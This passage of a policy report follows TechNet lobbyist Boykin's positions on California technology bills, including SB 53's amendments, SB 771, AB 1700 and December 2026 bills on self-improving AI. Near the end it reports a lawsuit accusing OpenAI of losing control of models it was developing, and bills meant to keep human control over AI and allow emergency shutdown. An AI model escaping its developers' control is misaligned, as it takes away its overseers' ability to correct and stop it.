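|---|---|---|
| Revenue that triggers the main duties | $100 million | $500 million |
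| Independent audits | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Theft of a model's weights | Reportable | Reportable if it causes death or injury |
| Assessments of risk from internal use | Published | Confidential summaries to the state |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on these risks |
| Deaths or serious injuries that count as catastrophic | More than 100 | More than 50 |

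Only the last change broadened the bill. The change on weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, may be the most serious loss for safety. A company no longer has to report the theft of weights unless it leads to death or injury, and a warning is much less useful by then.

### TechNet's remaining objections

TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and CCIA kept their "oppose unless amended" position. In a joint letter that the committee quoted, they welcomed the amendments but said several problems remained.

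Their first objection was to the revenue threshold. They argued that small companies can build dangerous models too, and gave the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example. The governor's experts had made the same point, and had also warned against thresholds based on a company's size. But DeepSeek is a poor example for TechNet's case, because by most estimates it used far fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train the models that made it famous, so a threshold based only on computing power would have missed it as well. The letter also said the bill covered only models from companies with at least $500 million in revenue, but the bill also required smaller frontier developers to report incidents and publish basic information.

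The groups had a better point about modified models. They wanted the bill to say that the original developer is not responsible for a model that an unrelated company has substantially changed. Other companies often adapt frontier models, sometimes in ways that make them riskier, and the developer may have no way of knowing, especially if anyone can download the model.

They also called the new whistleblower rules unnecessary, because existing law protects employees who report violations and unsafe working conditions. The governor's experts had explained that an AI company could ignore its own safety policy without breaking any law, and an employee who reported that might have no protection.

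The groups complained that a company could be fined $1 million for a paperwork error, and asked for at least 60 days to fix a violation before the state could penalise it. The $1 million was a maximum, and the actual fine depended on how serious the violation was. For a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue, even the maximum would be less than 0.2% of that revenue. Allowing time to fix a violation makes sense for a missing web page, but less sense for an incident that a company failed to report.

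The committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions, since the latest amendments appeared only late in the week before its September 11 hearing. This probably doesn't apply to TechNet, because the joint letter discussed the September 5 text in detail, including the lower fine, and still asked for changes.

Newsom signed the bill on September 29, according to his office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* listed TechNet among the opponents. Among large developers, however, Anthropic had endorsed the bill, and Meta, which was a TechNet member (as Facebook) around the start of 2017, called the law "a positive step". A trade association can therefore be more hostile to a bill than the companies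 the bill would regulate.

### Federal rules instead of state ones

TechNet would prefer Congress to regulate AI. Its chief executive, Linda Moore, set out this position in response to President Trump's proposed national framework for AI legislation. TechNet wants federal rules that focus on high-risk uses and national security, with technical standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and that avoid "a patchwork of conflicting state laws".

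The industry used a similar argument against SB 1047. In a May 2024 letter published by SIIA (2024), a trade association for software and information companies, a coalition said AI safety was "appropriately being addressed at the federal level".

Many of SB 53's supporters agreed that federal rules would be better. Anthropic told the committee that frontier AI safety is "ideally addressed at the federal level", but that AI progress "won't wait for consensus in Washington". The two sides mainly disagreed about what states should do in the meantime. Moore said it was "past time" for Congress to advance a law, but Congress's delay is also a reason for a state to act first.

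Differences between state laws do cost companies some money. New York's RAISE Act, a similar law on frontier models, requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours, while SB 53 usually gives them 15 days. A company can satisfy both by using the shorter deadline, but it still has to check whether the two laws define an incident in the same way. Dozens of such laws would require much more of this work, though only a handful of companies train models this large, and they can afford the lawyers.

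SB 53 deals with part of this problem by overriding local rules on frontier models and letting the Office of Emergency Services designate federal laws or guidance that are at least as strict as the law's own requirements. In February 2026, Wiener said the law would make a good national standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

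California legislators from both parties had already opposed a federal proposal to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. They argued in the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *Bipartisan Coalition Defends California’s Role in Responsible AI Innovation* (2025) that the ban would endanger public safety and take power from the states. They also noted that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California. That supports their claim that regulation has not driven the industry away, but it also means a bad California law could do unusual damage.

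### SB 813 and the bills of December 2026

Newsom signed another AI safety bill, SB 813, in 2026. Senator Jerry McNerney, a Democrat from Pleasanton, wrote it, and the AI policy nonprofit Fathom sponsored it, according to Telecompaper's *Californian law-makers back voluntary AI safety framework with third-party checks*. The law creates a voluntary system in which independent verification organisations assess AI models. These organisations must have suitable expertise and credible methods, and must be independent of the companies they assess.

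Senator Jerry McNerney said in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* that California was taking the lead because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to. It is unclear what position TechNet or Boykin took on McNerney's bill. The bill's system is voluntary, so it gives TechNet less to object to than the compulsory audits that legislators removed from SB 53.

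Legislators proposed much stricter rules when the new session opened on December 7, 2026. Senator Josh Becker's Keeping Human Control of AI Act aims to slow recursive self-improvement, in which companies use AI to build more capable AI. Frontier developers would have to publish monthly reports on how they use their computing power, according to Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026). If progress threatened security or developers' control of their systems, the Office of Emergency Services could restrict research, limit how much of it AI automates, or delay a company's internal use of a new model.

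The bill would also cap the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving labs can use for self-improvement, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). The state would adjust the caps every quarter. Attorney General Rob Bonta supports the bill and linked it to a lawsuit he filed in November that accuses OpenAI of losing control of models it was developing.

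McNerney introduced a bill to pause work on self-improving AI and another to require continuous human oversight of AI development by outside evaluators. The package also includes emergency shutdown plans for unsafe AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). Shutdown was one of the main requirements of SB 1047.

Neither TechNet nor Boykin appears in Focal News's main report on these bills. If TechNet opposes them, it can reuse several of its arguments from 2025. Becker's bill singles out particular companies, would make them disclose sensitive information about their research, and covers national security matters that TechNet wants Congress to handle. The bill would also turn the Office of Emergency Services, which mainly collects reports under SB 53, into a regulator that can limit what companies build. TechNet would probably oppose that change much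 more strongly than it opposed SB 53.

### SB 771 and liability for social media

On July 9, 2025, Boykin signed a letter opposing SB 771, a bill by Senator Henry Stern, a Los Angeles-area Democrat. The bill would have let people sue large social media companies whose algorithms helped violate California's civil rights laws, including those against violent threats and intimidation.

The case for the bill began with platforms' decisions to moderate less. Hate speech on Twitter, now X, rose by about 50% after Elon Musk took over in 2022 and loosened its rules, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 771 (Stern)* (2025). Meta announced in 2025 that it would drop restrictions on topics such as immigration and gender. The bill's supporters argued that a platform should answer for its own conduct when its algorithm promotes unlawful threats, as any other business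 would.

In the letter, TechNet (2025) argued that the threat of lawsuits would make platforms remove too much. Users could report posts they merely disliked, and platforms might take them down without checking, to avoid being sued. Boykin called this a "heckler's veto". The worry is reasonable, because a platform usually loses very little by removing a lawful post and could have faced an expensive lawsuit for leaving up an unlawful one.

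Other parts of the letter are weaker. Boykin wrote that nobody agrees on what counts as harmful content, but the bill relied on existing civil rights laws, which cover much less than "harmful content" does. He also predicted that platforms would probably remove direct messaging, since people could use it to bully teenagers, but private messages between users have little to do with an algorithm that chooses what to promote.

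He said penalties could reach billions of dollars for each violation. The July text may have differed, but the bill that reached Newsom capped the penalty for an intentional violation at $1 million, or $2 million if the victim was a minor.

Boykin's main legal argument in the letter was that SB 771 would "almost certainly be struck down in court" because the First Amendment protects a platform's choices about which posts to show, and Section 230, a federal law, protects platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post.

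The first reason is well supported. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which included the Texas case that Boykin cited, the US Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about its feed as expression. But the Court did not decide whether this covers algorithms that respond only to users' behaviour, so "almost certainly" was too strong.

He cited *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) to support his point about Section 230, but the Supreme Court decided that case under an anti-terrorism law and did not rule on Section 230. The Court found that Twitter had not aided a terrorist attack merely by hosting and recommending the attackers' material. That finding would have been a useful argument against SB 771, since the bill also covered aiding a violation.

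His two reasons are also in tension, because if a feed is the platform's own expression, it is harder to argue that the platform is only passing on other people's. A federal appeals court used this reasoning in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), when it held that Section 230 did not protect TikTok's recommendations. The letter did not address that ruling, which does not bind courts in California.

Newsom vetoed SB 771 on October 13, 2025, the same day he acted on SB 243 and AB 1064. He called the bill premature and said the state should first find out whether its existing civil rights laws cover harm done through algorithms. TechNet got the result it wanted, but Newsom did not adopt its constitutional argument.

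### AB 1700 and the e-Safety Commission

Boykin took a milder tone in his April 2026 letter on AB 1700, Josh Lowenthal's bill to create an e-Safety Commission. The commission would have written guidelines, reviewed technology for checking users' ages and overseen enforcement. TechNet called the bill "a work in progress" that did not explain what powers the commission would have or how it would enforce its guidelines.

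His main objection was that a new body would overlap with existing regulation. He wrote that California already has laws on privacy, consumer protection and civil rights, that the attorney general enforces them against technology companies, and that a new body would create uncertainty "without clear evidence of a regulatory gap". He had made almost the same argument against SB 300 in January.

His evidence for it was mixed. The letter cites the attorney general's advice that existing laws apply to AI, which supports his point. It also cites an announcement that the attorney general and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who was to receive the letter, were introducing a new bill on social media. This weakens his point, because the attorney general presumably saw gaps in existing law.

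Boykin could have cited a stronger example, SB 976, the 2024 law on addictive feeds that TechNet had opposed. It already requires the attorney general to write rules on checking users' ages, and a commission reviewing the same technology could easily have reached different conclusions.

The letter does not give Lowenthal's case for the bill. The best argument for a commission is probably that several California laws now depend on knowing a user's age, and one specialist body could apply them more consistently than if each law had its own rules. That would answer some of Boykin's objection only if the commission replaced some existing duties instead of adding to them. It is unclear whether AB 1700 became law.

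### Software taxes and the other three states

TechNet also campaigned against a sales tax on software in June 2026. California generally charges sales tax on physical goods, so software that customers download or use online usually isn't taxed. Taxing it would raise costs for the businesses and consumers who buy it, so TechNet could find allies outside the technology industry. It is unclear whether Boykin spoke for the campaign.

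The sources consulted on Boykin's lobbying do not cover his work in Arizona, Nevada or Hawaii.
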